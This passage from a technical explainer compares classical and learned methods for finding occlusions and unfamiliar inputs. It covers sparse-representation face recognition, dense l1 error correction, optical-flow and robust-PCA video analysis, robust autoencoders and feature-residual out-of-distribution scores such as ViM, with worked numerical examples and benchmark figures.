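| 30% | 100 | 98.5 |
| 40% | 100 | 90.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 65.3 |
| 60% | 99.3 | not tested |
| 70% | 90.7 | not tested |
| 80% | 37.5 | not tested |
| 90% | 7.1 | not tested |

A covered block harms recognition much more than the same number of scattered corrupted pixels. Wright and colleagues report that recognition breaks down at about 30% for blocks and 60% for random corruption, and they relate the gap to the difference between worst-case and random errors in the theory of l1 decoding. These figures are for identifying one of 38 people and do not measure how well the occlusion map matches the true block. SRC can name the right person even when the map is rather poor.

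SRC did worse on real disguises. The AR database includes pictures of people wearing sunglasses or scarves. At 80 by 60 pixels, SRC correctly identified 87% of people in sunglasses but only 59.5% of people in scarves. A scarf covers more than 40% of the face, well above the fraction at which SRC starts to fail on blocks. The pictures were also less well aligned and covered fewer lighting conditions. In one failure shown by Ma and colleagues, the photograph with the largest coefficient for a face behind a scarf was of a bearded man. His beard reproduced part of the scarf, so e did not have to include that part.

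SRC treats each pixel's error separately, so it penalises the errors from a solid scarf no differently from the same errors scattered over the face. One remedy is to divide the picture into blocks and recognise each one separately, since a scarf covers some blocks and leaves others clean. This raised recognition rates to 97.5% for sunglasses and 93.5% for scarves, but Wright and colleagues concede in the 2011 tutorial that the choice of blocks is somewhat arbitrary.

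A Markov random field is a more principled way to use the fact that occlusions are contiguous. It is a probability model in which each pixel's state, covered or clear, depends on the states of its neighbours. The recognition method alternates between fitting the face using only the pixels currently marked clear and marking each pixel again based on both its residual and its neighbours' labels.

Suppose a pixel on the scarf happens to match the chin behind it. Its residual is small, so marking it as covered adds a penalty of, say, 2. If each disagreement with a neighbour adds a penalty of 1 and all four neighbours are marked covered, marking the pixel as clear adds 4. The model therefore marks it as covered, and the map has no hole there. For the same reason, the model tends to mark a single odd pixel on an uncovered cheek as clear, which makes it less suitable for scattered errors.

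With the same training pictures and resolution, l1 minimisation combined with a Markov random field recognised 99–100% of faces with sunglasses and 97–97.5% of those with scarves. Even at 13 by 9 pixels, it recognised nearly 90%.

### When most of the pixels are wrong

Candes and Tao's analysis does not explain how a method can identify a face when 60% of its pixels are random, because it relies on restricted isometry, which a dictionary of faces does not have. Their decoder also needs more pixels per image than there are photographs in the dictionary. Faces that look distinct to us are very similar as vectors of pixel values. In *Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization*, Wright and Ma (2008) treated the Extended Yale B pictures as vectors of 8,064 values, scaled to length 1. The smallest inner product between any picture and the average direction was 0.723, where 1 would mean the same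 direction. Random directions in so many dimensions would have inner products close to zero.

Wright and Ma call such a bundle of similar vectors a bouquet, and model each photograph as a shared average face plus a little independent Gaussian noise. The number of photographs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, m, which grows without limit. The true picture is a non-negative mixture of some of these photographs, and the number in the mixture grows more slowly than m. (An abstract of the published version, *Dense Error Correction via L1 Minimization*, does not require the mixture to be non-negative.) Their theorem holds for any fixed fraction of errors below 1, even 0.99. As m grows, minimising ‖f‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ recovers every such mixture for almost all combinations of error positions and signs, however large the errors are.

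The number of photographs in the mixture has to be limited. Determining the coefficients of k photographs requires at least k uncorrupted pixels, and because errors may cover any fraction of the image, no fixed share of its pixels is guaranteed to be uncorrupted. Faces easily meet this limit, because only the few photographs of one person should contribute.

Tight bundling helps because a mixture of photographs can then reproduce a large error only with large coefficients. Swapping one photograph for another changes the mixture only slightly, so the minimisation would have to magnify that small difference. If two columns differ by 0.005 at a pixel, cancelling an error of 0.5 there takes coefficients of about +100 and −100. That adds about 200 to ‖f‖₁, while leaving the error in e adds only 0.5 to ‖e‖₁. The total penalty falls only if the same combination cancels more than about 400 such errors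 at once without creating new ones elsewhere, and random errors almost never fit such a pattern. The penalty on f therefore keeps the errors in e, even when there are many of them.

The proof considers the solid whose corners are the photographs together with a positive and a negative unit vector for each pixel. The method recovers the true f and e when the corners they use lie on a common face of that solid, and Wright and Ma show that the probability of this tends to 1. In their simulations, the fraction of errors the method could correct also seemed to approach 100% as the pictures got larger.

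"Almost all" does not guarantee security, because an attacker can look for an exception. For example, an attacker can cover most of the face with an aligned photograph of a second person. If 14 pixels in the 20-pixel example show the second person and the other six show the first, explaining the input as the first person plus an error gives an objective value of 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. Explaining it as the second person plus an error gives 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, which is the minimum. SRC therefore identifies the face as the second person's, with a concentration index of 1, the maximum, and the occlusion map marks the six pixels that still show the real face as occluded.

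This does not contradict the theorem. The errors in this attack are the differences between two faces in the dictionary, so their positions and signs exactly match a change that the photographs can produce. The share of all possible patterns that have this property approaches zero as m grows, but an attacker needs only a photograph of an enrolled person to print one. A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because the input is mostly a picture of someone else.

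### Was l1 minimisation necessary?

SRC puts l1 penalties on both the coefficients and the error. Critics doubted that either penalty was needed, and in 2011 Qinfeng Shi and others argued that ordinary least squares was enough. Their first alternative minimises ‖y − Af‖₂ and selects the person with the smallest residual. Their second adds columns to the dictionary for typical blocks of occlusion, such as sunglasses and scarves.

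They also questioned the mixture model. They stacked pictures of everyone in the AR database into one matrix and found that it was not close to a low-dimensional space. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues reply that the theory concerns the pictures of one person, and that the stacked set included covered and imperfectly aligned faces. They found the low-dimensional structure when they used unoccluded pictures of one person at a time.

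Shi and others reported a recognition rate of around 40% for l1 minimisation on AR, against 78% for least squares with the extra columns. The comparison was uneven because the l1 method received only 300 random combinations of the 19,800 pixel values, while least squares received all the pixel values. With 300 measurements, the l1 solution can have at most 300 nonzero entries, far fewer than the number of pixels under a scarf, so random combinations that work well for clean faces do not help with covered ones.

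In tests on Extended Yale B, every method was given all the pixels. At 60% random corruption, SRC correctly identified 99.3% of people, while the two least-squares methods identified 59.4% and 59.9%. When a block covered 30% of the face, the rates were 98.5% for SRC, 87.4% for plain least squares and 92.7% for least squares with the extra columns.

The AR results are less one-sided, although they come from SRC's inventors. At 80 by 60 pixels, plain least squares correctly identified 85% of people in scarves, compared with 59.5% for SRC. At full resolution, with five training pictures per person, SRC's overall recognition rate was 80%, compared with 68.5% for plain least squares and 77.75% with the extra columns. SRC's clearest advantage was on screaming faces, where it reached 88% and both alternatives reached about 60%. For sunglasses under one of the three lighting conditions, the rate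 was 88% with the extra columns and 75% with SRC.

Another group of critics proposed collaborative representation, which replaces the l1 penalty on f with a squared l2 penalty. They argued that SRC works because it fits the input using the photographs of all the people jointly, and that the sparsity of the coefficients matters little. When the error is also measured by its squared length, the best f is y multiplied by a precomputed matrix, which is very fast to calculate. But their version for corrupted faces keeps an l1 penalty on the error.

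The robustness to sparse errors comes from the penalty on e, and the least-squares results on Extended Yale B show what happens without it. The case for an l1 penalty on f is weaker. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues list an l2 penalty on f with an l1 penalty on e as a reasonable choice, and say that a penalty on f may be unnecessary when there are more pixels than photographs. They also accept that squared error is optimal when the error is dense Gaussian noise.

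Regularised robust coding moves further from a fixed penalty. It gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, fits the face by weighted least squares with a penalty on f, computes new weights from the residuals r, and repeats. The weight is

w(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(μ(r² − δ)))

where δ is the squared residual at which the weight is one half, and μ sets how sharply it falls. With μδ = 8, a pixel that fits perfectly has a weight of 0.9997, and one whose squared residual is twice δ has a weight of 0.0003. Huber's loss, written in the same form, would still give a weight of 0.71 to a pixel whose squared residual is twice its threshold λ². Robust coding thus stops listening to badly fitting pixels almost entirely, much as hard thresholding does, and it needs a good starting point for the same reason.

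The low weights can serve as an occlusion map. But the method sets δ so that a chosen share of the pixels falls below it, and choosing that share requires guessing how much of a face is likely to be covered. Even an untouched face then has some low-weight pixels, so a low weight alone is a poor reason to flag an image.

### Alignment, lighting and time

All of these methods assume that the new face lines up with the training faces pixel by pixel. If it is shifted or turned, pixel values change along every edge of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the error is no longer sparse. Ma and colleagues add a step that aligns the new face with the training faces, but they show that it fails on an extreme pose.

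The training pictures must also cover enough lighting conditions for a mixture of them to match the lighting in a new picture, so one passport photograph per person is not enough. Ma and colleagues describe apparatus that lights a person from the front and rear in a sequence of patterns and produces 38 training images. This is practical for staff who need access to a building, but not for identifying people from old photographs.

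SRC was also slow. On full-resolution AR pictures of 100 people, with five training pictures each, Wright, Ganesh and colleagues' program took an average of 259 seconds per test picture on a desktop computer. They had not tried to make it efficient, and faster versions followed. *Sparse Representation Classification Beyond ℓ1 Minimization and the Subspace Assumption* (2015) replaces l1 minimisation with a quick screening of the training images, and reports comparable accuracy at much greater speed.

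Work on such methods continued at least until 2019, when *Low Rank Laplacian Uniform Mixed Model for Robust Face Recognition* (Dong, 2019) proposed a model for errors that are partly structured and partly not, as when a face is both covered and noisy. By then the field had largely switched to deep neural networks trained on very large collections of faces, which face recognition systems now use. The network converts a picture into a list of a few hundred numbers, and the system compares that list with the stored list for each enrolled person. One photograph is often enough to enrol someone, and the system treats a face as a stranger's if its list is not close enough to any stored one.

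Developers mostly handle occlusion by training the network on faces with real or artificial masks, glasses and blocks, so that it learns to rely on the visible parts. Some add a second network that outlines the covered region and suppresses the features computed from it. The second network maps the occlusion directly, but it learns what coverings look like from examples, whereas SRC needed only photographs of uncovered faces.

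## How are occlusions found in video?

In video, the previous frame predicts most of the next one, so no dictionary of reference photographs is needed. If a bus moves five pixels to the right, its pixel values reappear that far to the right in the next frame. But the strip of wall just ahead of the bus disappears behind it, and another strip comes into view at its rear. Shifting pixels can't account for either strip. A program can find occlusions by searching for pixels that no motion explains, without knowing what a bus or a wall looks like.

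### Motion plus a sparse error

Optical flow is a field of motion vectors, one per pixel, that carries one frame onto the next. Ayvaci, Raptis and Soatto (2012), in *Sparse Occlusion Detection with Optical Flow*, estimate the flow and the occluded region together. Let I₁ and I₂ be consecutive greyscale frames, and let v(p) be the motion of the pixel at position p. Apart from the sign of the error, their model is

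I₂(p + v(p)) = I₁(p) + e(p) + z(p)

Without e and z, this equation is the brightness-constancy assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, which holds for matte surfaces under steady light. The term z is small and dense, and covers sensor noise, rounding and slight departures from the assumption. The term e can be large, but it is nonzero only where something hides the point in the second frame. If the frames are close together in time, little of the scene disappears between them, so e is sparse. If the two frames are swapped, e is nonzero at the newly revealed pixels instead.

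For small motions, I₂(p + v) is close to I₂(p) + ∇I·v, where the gradient ∇I gives the rate at which brightness changes across and down the picture. With I_t for the difference I₂ − I₁, the method minimises

½‖∇I·v + I_t − e‖₂² + λ‖We‖₁ + μ TV(v)

The first term penalises the noise. The second penalises marking pixels as occluded, with a weight for each pixel on the diagonal of the matrix W. The third is the total variation of the flow, which adds up the differences between neighbouring motion vectors. It is needed because each pixel supplies only one equation for three unknowns, the two components of v and the value of e. Total variation favours uniform motion within an object but allows an abrupt jump at its edge.

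When all the weights are 1, the best e for a given flow comes from soft thresholding, which amounts to using Huber's loss. In *Occlusion Detection and Motion Estimation via Convex Optimization*, an earlier report on the same method, Raptis, Ayvaci and Soatto (2010) point out that the l1 penalty is larger for a high-contrast occlusion than for a faint one, although only the occluded area should count. They therefore solve the problem first with equal weights, then reset each weight to 1/(|e| + 0.001) and solve it again, repeating the last two steps a few times.

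Suppose that λ is 0.01, as in their experiments, that the flow stays fixed, and that two pixels have residuals of 0.30 and 0.05. The first pass estimates errors of 0.29 and 0.04. The new weights, about 3.4 and 24, raise the thresholds to 0.034 and 0.24, so the second pass gives 0.27 and 0, and only the first pixel stays in the occlusion map. Reweighting makes the map cleaner, but the map may then miss an obstacle that is close in brightness to whatever it hides.

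Each weighted problem is convex, so the solver can reach its global minimum from any starting point. The sequence of problems only approximates the original one, which penalises the number of occluded pixels and is NP-hard.

Raptis and colleagues tested the method on seven sequences from Middlebury, a standard optical-flow benchmark, and compared it with an earlier graph-cut method. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are occluded, and recall is the share of occluded pixels that the method flags.

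| Sequence | Graph cuts | Sparse error |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| RubberWhale | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Hydrangea | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Grove2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Grove3 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Urban2 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Urban3 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The sparse-error method does best on all seven sequences, but that is a small sample, and the labels may favour it. Middlebury had no occlusion labels, so Raptis and colleagues made their own, starting from the pixels with a high residual under the true motion and correcting obvious mistakes by hand. They had to choose λ and μ by trial and error, and the faster of their two solvers took between 90 and 360 seconds per sequence.

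The weakest result is on Hydrangea, whose leaves and petals hide the background in intricate shapes. Assuming that covered pixels form solid regions greatly improved recognition of faces partly covered by scarves. But when Raptis and colleagues added a similar preference to their video method, the method missed many occlusions with complicated outlines.

### Splitting a whole clip into background and foreground

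Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) uses many frames at once. In Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, the starting point is a matrix M with one column per frame and one row per pixel. If nothing moves and the light is steady, all the columns are equal and M has rank 1, the rank being the number of linearly independent columns. Changes in the background may add a few more dimensions. Moving objects alter a minority of the entries. The method splits M into a low-rank background L and a sparse foreground S by solving

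minimise ‖L‖₊ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

Here ‖L‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the nuclear norm replaces a count with a sum, just as the l1 size replaces the number of errors with the sum of their absolute values. The standard λ is 1/√max(n₁, n₂) for n₁ pixels per frame and n₂ frames. The problem is convex, and solving it estimates the background from the same frames that the moving objects corrupt.

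For an n by n matrix, Candès and colleagues prove that the split is exactly right, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰ for a constant c, under these conditions:

- The rank of L is at most a constant times n/(μ log² n). In this formula μ measures how far the background's singular vectors concentrate on a few pixels or frames.
- S has at most a fixed fraction of nonzero entries.
- The positions of those entries are uniformly random.

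The errors can have any size or sign. In a simulation with n = 3,000 and a background of rank 150, the method recovered the background almost perfectly when 10% of the entries were wrong.

The condition on μ rules out a background that is itself sparse, such as a black scene with one bright pixel, which could equally belong to L or S. Random positions rule out a foreground that is itself low-rank, because scattered errors almost never line up in the matrix. Errors do line up when a person stands still, which alters the same rows in every column, or when a hand covers the lens for one frame, which fills a single column. In both cases S has rank 1, so it might pass for background.

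### An object that stops moving

A small example shows how the split depends on movement. Suppose a camera films a dark corridor, nine pixels wide, for nine frames. Every pixel of the empty corridor has the value 0.2, and λ is 1/3. A lamp of brightness 0.8 crosses the corridor at one pixel per frame, which puts nine errors of 0.6 along the diagonal of M. The empty corridor has a nuclear norm of 1.8 and the errors add 9 × 0.6/3 = 1.8, for a total of 3.6. Treating the whole film as background would give a total of 7.2. The optimality test of Candès and colleagues confirms that 3.6 is the minimum, so S contains only the lamp.

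Now suppose the lamp stays on the middle pixel in every frame. Treating it as foreground still gives a total of 3.6. All nine columns are identical, so M has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is √9 times the length of one column. That length is √(8 × 0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.98, so the nuclear norm is about 2.94. The split with the lowest total therefore puts the lamp in the background and leaves S empty.

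If the lamp is in view for at most five of the nine frames, the total is lowest when all of the lamp is in the foreground. If it is in view for seven or more, moving some of its brightness into the background lowers the total.

Candès and colleagues took 200 frames of a real video of an airport hall, each 176 by 144 pixels, and made each frame a column of a matrix with 25,344 rows. They split the matrix into a low-rank part, which showed the background, and a sparse part, which showed the walking pedestrians. One person who never moved appeared in the background. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such videos, because the pixels of a pedestrian are adjacent rather than scattered. The split still looked good, though it took 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time.

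Robust PCA and optical flow both miss an obstruction that is present throughout the video, which is a serious gap in a detector of corrupted inputs. If a fixed camera has had mud on its lens since the first frame, robust PCA assigns the mud to the background, and optical flow misses it because zero motion explains it perfectly. Both methods compare frames with one another, so detecting a permanent obstruction requires a reference recorded before it appeared.

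### Which ordinary events raise false alarms?

Cars and pedestrians cause occlusions in almost every frame of a street scene. An alarm triggered by any nonzero error would go off almost constantly, so a practical system needs another criterion, such as how much of the picture the error covers. Other events also cause large errors where nothing blocks the view.

A change of lighting affects the two methods differently. If a cloud dims every pixel by 30%, brightness constancy fails across the whole picture. In robust PCA, the dimmed frame is 0.7 times the usual background column, so the rank stays at 1. When Candès and colleagues split a 250-frame video of a lobby with several drastic lighting changes, the low-rank part captured the main lighting states. A moving shadow has no such simple form and tends to end up in S, like a moving object. Raptis and colleagues filter the frames to reduce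 the effect of lighting when they first estimate the flow. They return to the original frames for the reweighting, because filtering makes occlusion detection less accurate.

Reflections break the assumption of matte surfaces. A highlight that slides across a car door changes pixel values without hiding any part of the door. Estellers and Soatto, in *Occlusion Detection by Temporal Integration of Optical Flow*, separate such effects from occlusions by adding up violations of brightness constancy over several frames relative to one reference frame. The total grows in occluded areas.

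Fast motion is a problem because the linear formula for brightness holds only over short distances. Raptis and colleagues therefore first estimate the flow on shrunken copies of the frames, where motions are shorter, and refine it at each larger size. Halving a frame four times turns a motion of 32 pixels into one of 2. Fast motion also makes the true error less sparse. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) explains that sparsity at a finite frame rate means the occluded area is small relative to the picture. An object 100 pixels tall newly covers 2% of a 224 by 224 picture if it moves 10 pixels between frames, and 20% if it moves 100 pixels.

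Camera shake is a bigger problem for robust PCA than for optical flow. A one-pixel shift of the whole picture changes pixel values along every edge in the background, so the outlines of stationary objects can appear in S. Optical flow measures the shift as one more motion, although the shift also slightly changes which parts of the scene are hidden behind near objects. Some systems remove camera motion. *DynEoMT* (2026), a method for finding moving objects, discards pixels with unreliable flow, fits models of camera motion with 2 to 12 parameters to the rest, and subtracts the fitted motion from the flow.

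### What recent work keeps of the split

Low-rank plus sparse models remain in use where targets are small and training data are scarce. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes them as a dominant model-based approach in its field. Many versions add a third term for noise, following *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010), which proved that the error in the recovered background is then at most proportional to the noise level. *Alternating minimization for square root principal component pursuit* (2025) applies a three-part model to very dark, noisy video.

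Researchers have changed the sparse part of the model more than the background part. In *Robust Principal Component Completion*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a foreground object replaces the background rather than being added to it. In the standard split, S holds the difference between the object and whatever it hides, so a dark coat in front of a dark wall nearly vanishes from S. Their method instead labels each pixel as object or background and fits the background only to the pixels labeled as background.

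On four surveillance videos, this method had F-measures between 0.58 and 0.72, against 0.17 to 0.25 for standard robust PCA. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the new method gives a yes-or-no answer, while the score for robust PCA is an average over all thresholds, including very bad ones. Wang, Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same videos, using the true masks. Their criticism of thresholds still holds, because the older methods did well only within a narrow range, which would be hard to find without labelled footage.

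Other work gives the sparse part more structure. Mondal, Indibi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Spatiotemporally Contiguous Anomaly Detection Using Tensor Decomposition*, favour anomalies that are contiguous in space and time, and score the extracted anomalies statistically. *Nuclear Diffusion Models for Low-Rank Background Suppression in Videos* (2025) keeps the nuclear norm for the background but replaces the l1 penalty with a model of images learned by a generative network, because real foregrounds are often not truly sparse. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RPCANet++*, turn the steps of a robust PCA solver into layers of a trained network, with separate modules for background and objects.

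Many current video anomaly detection methods don't use an explicit split. *M2S2L* (2025), for example, trains a network on normal appearance and motion, an approach related to the autoencoders in the next section.

Optical-flow methods often use a consistency check in place of the sparse error. The program estimates the flow forwards and backwards, follows a pixel into the next frame, and uses the backward flow there to return. Suppose a patch of wall moves 5 pixels right because the camera is turning, and ends up behind a car that moved 12 pixels right. The backward flow at that place belongs to the car, so the return trip ends 7 pixels from the start. *FlowIt* (2026) trains a network to output an occlusion map directly, and labels a pixel as visible if this discrepancy is below 2 pixels. *Learning Motion-Appearance Coupling Priors for Solving Video Inverse Problems* (2026) attributes large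 discrepancies to either occlusion or an error in the estimated flow, so a failed check does not prove that the pixel is hidden.

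## Can learned models supply the residual, and does it flag unfamiliar inputs?

Face methods rely on aligned photographs of the right people, and video methods rely on neighbouring frames. A detector for single photographs of arbitrary scenes has neither, so it needs another description of normal inputs. Neural networks can learn one from examples.

### From a subspace to what a model can produce

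A dictionary of raw images works badly for arbitrary scenes because mixing images does not move the objects in them. For example, if normal inputs are strips of 20 pixels, each black except for one white pixel, the average of two different strips has two grey pixels, not one white pixel halfway between them. The dictionary therefore needs 20 columns, one for each position, but mixtures of these columns can reproduce any strip, so no input leaves a residual. An l1 penalty on the coefficients does not help, because each column is identical to a one-pixel error and incurs the same penalty.

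But the only unknown in a normal strip is the position of the white pixel. A program that records the position and draws a white pixel there reproduces every normal strip, but not a strip with two white pixels. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns such a program. Its encoder E turns an input y into a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into an input. Training minimises the difference between y and D(E(y)) over many examples, and the residual of a new input is y − D(E(y)).

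Zhou and Paffenroth (2017) point out in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders* that if E and D are linear and the training loss is the squared error, the best autoencoder is ordinary principal component analysis. A subspace model is therefore a special case of an autoencoder. With nonlinear layers, the outputs can form a curved surface, and an input counts as normal if it is close to something the decoder can produce.

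Generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, offer two more options. Some work like a decoder, so a detector can search for the code whose output is closest to y and use the difference between y and that output as the residual. Others compute a probability density for any input, called its likelihood, and a detector can flag inputs with low likelihood.

### The robust deep autoencoder

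An autoencoder trained on corrupted images may learn to reproduce the corruption. Zhou and Paffenroth deal with this by combining an autoencoder with the low-rank plus sparse split of robust principal component analysis. With one training image in each row of X, their method minimises

‖L − D(E(L))‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X

L no longer has to have low rank, but the autoencoder has to reproduce it well. The algorithm starts with S = 0 and repeats three steps:

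1. Train the autoencoder on L = X − S.
2. Replace L with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
3. Set S to X − L and soft-threshold each entry by λ.

Suppose a pixel that should be 0 has been corrupted to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.2. The remainder is 0.8, and subtracting λ = 0.1 gives an entry of 0.7 in S. In the next round the autoencoder trains on 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 instead of 1, so the corrupted pixel has less influence on what it learns. The problem is not convex, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best split, although it converged in the experiments.

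Zhou and Paffenroth took 784-pixel handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and inverted between 10 and 350 pixels in each. They trained an ordinary and a robust autoencoder on the corrupted images alone, then measured how well a standard classifier could identify the digits from each network's codes. With up to about 50 corrupted pixels, the two did equally well. With 80 to 300, error rates were up to 30% higher with the ordinary autoencoder, which had learned to reproduce the noise. Above 300, both failed.

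To find whole images that do not belong, the method replaces ‖S‖₁ with the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of S, one per image. Soft thresholding then shrinks each row as a whole. With λ = 2, a row of length 5 shrinks to length 3, and any row shorter than 2 becomes zero. The method flags each image whose row is still nonzero. Sparsity here means that few images are wrong, and a flagged image may differ from its reconstruction at every pixel.

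Zhou and Paffenroth tested this version on 4,859 images of the digit 4 mixed with 265 images of other digits. Its best F-measure was 0.64, against 0.37 for isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector. They used the true labels to choose the settings of both methods, so an operator without labels should expect worse results. They did not include an ordinary autoencoder in this test, so the results do not show how much the separate S contributes.

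*Robust, Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy et al., 2017) proposes another robust autoencoder. It fits a curved surface to most of the data while allowing some of it to be arbitrarily corrupted, and can then test new inputs.

### Why a residual or likelihood can mislead

An autoencoder detects unfamiliar inputs only if it reconstructs them badly, and training it to reconstruct normal inputs well doesn't guarantee this. If the code is as long as the input, the network can copy any input. Even with a shorter code, a decoder that has learned to produce edges and strokes may be able to combine them into an object that was not in the training data.

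The usual remedy is to restrict the network's capacity, for example by shortening the code. In the strip example, a code that holds only one position cannot describe two white pixels. The right length is hard to choose because a network with too short a code also blurs normal images, and their residuals then cause false alarms.

An image's contrast also affects the size of its residual. Suppose an autoencoder recovers 90% of the contrast in a normal photograph of a zebra, whose pixels lie 0.5 above or below the average brightness. The residual is then 0.05 at each pixel. An unfamiliar object in fog, whose pixels lie 0.04 from the average, leaves a residual of 0.04 even if the autoencoder recovers none of it. Any threshold low enough to flag the object in fog would also flag the zebra. Dividing each residual by the image's contrast fixes this example, giving 0.1 for the zebra and 1 for the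 object in fog. But it would also raise the score of a normal photograph of a blank wall, in which most of the variation is sensor noise.

Likelihood can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs even when the generative model is good. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and others trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models generally assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, including those used for training.

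A simple model shows how an unfamiliar image can receive a higher density than a normal one. Suppose a normal image has 3,072 values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of its density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared values, and that sum is about 3,072. For an image whose values vary half as much, the sum is about 768, so its log density is higher by about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, even though the model would almost never generate such an image. House-number pictures are smoother and less varied than photographs, which raises their density in a similar way.

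Likelihood ratios are meant to cancel this advantage. Jie Ren and others proposed training a second generative model on images with randomly altered pixels, so that it learns general properties such as smoothness but less about the objects. The score is the difference between the two models' log likelihoods. Suppose an image of a cat has log likelihoods of −9,000 under the main model and −9,400 under the second, and an image of a house number has −6,000 and −6,100. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the cat has the higher score, 400 against 100. The correction depends on how well the second model captures those general properties, and a user has to decide how heavily to alter its training images.

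Large comparisons often leave these methods out. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excludes detectors based on generative models because nobody had shown that they scale to data like ImageNet and they were generally less competitive than classifier-based detectors.

### Residuals in a classifier's features

A trained classifier converts a picture's pixels into a feature vector h just before its last layer, often with one or two thousand entries. Two pictures of bicycles may differ at nearly every pixel and still have similar feature vectors, so alignment and contrast matter less when comparing feature vectors than when comparing pixels. The last layer turns h into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

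Some of the information in h is lost in the logits, because a change to h at right angles to the weights of every class leaves all the logits the same. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) recovers some of this information with a residual. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no constant term. It then finds the principal subspace, which contains the directions along which the feature vectors of training images have most of their squared length. The residual r is the part of h at right angles to that subspace.

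ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, treats the residual as evidence for an extra class, "none of the above". The logit of this class is α‖r‖₂, where α is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

ViM = exp(α‖r‖₂) / (exp(α‖r‖₂) + Σ exp(lᵢ))

The sum is over the logits lᵢ of the real classes. Ranking inputs by α‖r‖₂ − ln Σ exp(lᵢ) gives the same order, so an input scores high when its residual is large or its logits are small.

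For a two-dimensional example, let h = (h₁, h₂), and let the two classes have logits h₁ and −h₁. Training images have features near (4, 0) or (−4, 0), at an average distance of 0.5 from the horizontal axis. The horizontal axis is then the principal subspace, ‖r‖₂ is |h₂|, and α is 4/0.5 = 8.

| Feature vector | Probability of the likelier class, without ViM | ViM score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
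| (4, 1) | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| (4, 0.3) | 0.9997 | 0.17 |

The input at (4, 1) has the same logits as a typical training image but can be detected by its unusual residual. The input at (0.5, 0.5) has an ordinary residual and scores high because its logits are small. An unfamiliar object at (4, 0.3) would go undetected because both its logits and its residual look normal.

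ViM measures the residual by its Euclidean length and does not assume that the error is sparse. It cannot produce an occlusion map because the entries of h do not correspond to pixels.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM with several classifiers trained on ImageNet. For one called BiT, the AUROC on four sets of unfamiliar images was:

| Unfamiliar images | Highest class probability | Residual alone | ViM |
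|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Species from iNaturalist | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Varied web photographs (OpenImage-O) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Images selected to fool detectors (ImageNet-O) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Combining the residual with the logits helped on all four sets. But on iNaturalist, two other methods did better than ViM, and the residual alone did much worse than the class probability. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the iNaturalist images have small residuals, with an average length of 4.65, compared with 8.16 for the textures.

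### Near and far shifts in current comparisons

Species are hard to detect because they resemble things the classifier already knows. Benchmarks now report such near shifts separately from far ones. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets contain new categories but otherwise resemble the training data, while far datasets also differ obviously in style or subject. Zhang and colleagues tested ViM on four benchmarks, with these AUROC values:

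| Training data | Near: class probability | Near: ViM | Far: class probability | Far: ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.852 | 0.927 |

ViM beats the class probability on every far test but on only one of the four near tests. Among the 19 scores that need no retraining of the classifier and have results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ViM ranks third on far shifts and fourteenth on near ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet datasets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors, so results are lower on the near sets partly by definition, but that does not explain why ViM's rank falls. A more likely reason is that images of a new dog breed vary along the same directions in feature space as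 images of familiar breeds, while close-ups of woven cloth do not.

More recent results depend heavily on the classifier and how it represents images. *MahaVar* (2026) reports an average AUROC for ViM of 0.72 on near sets and 0.93 on far sets with one classifier, and about 0.80 and 0.92 with another. The paper's own score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from a class average, relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. The plain Mahalanobis distance matches ViM with the second classifier. With the first, it averages only 0.67 over all five datasets, but scaling every feature vector to length 1 raises the average to 0.87, ahead of ViM's 0.84. The length of a feature vector can therefore distort this distance, much as contrast distorts a pixel residual.

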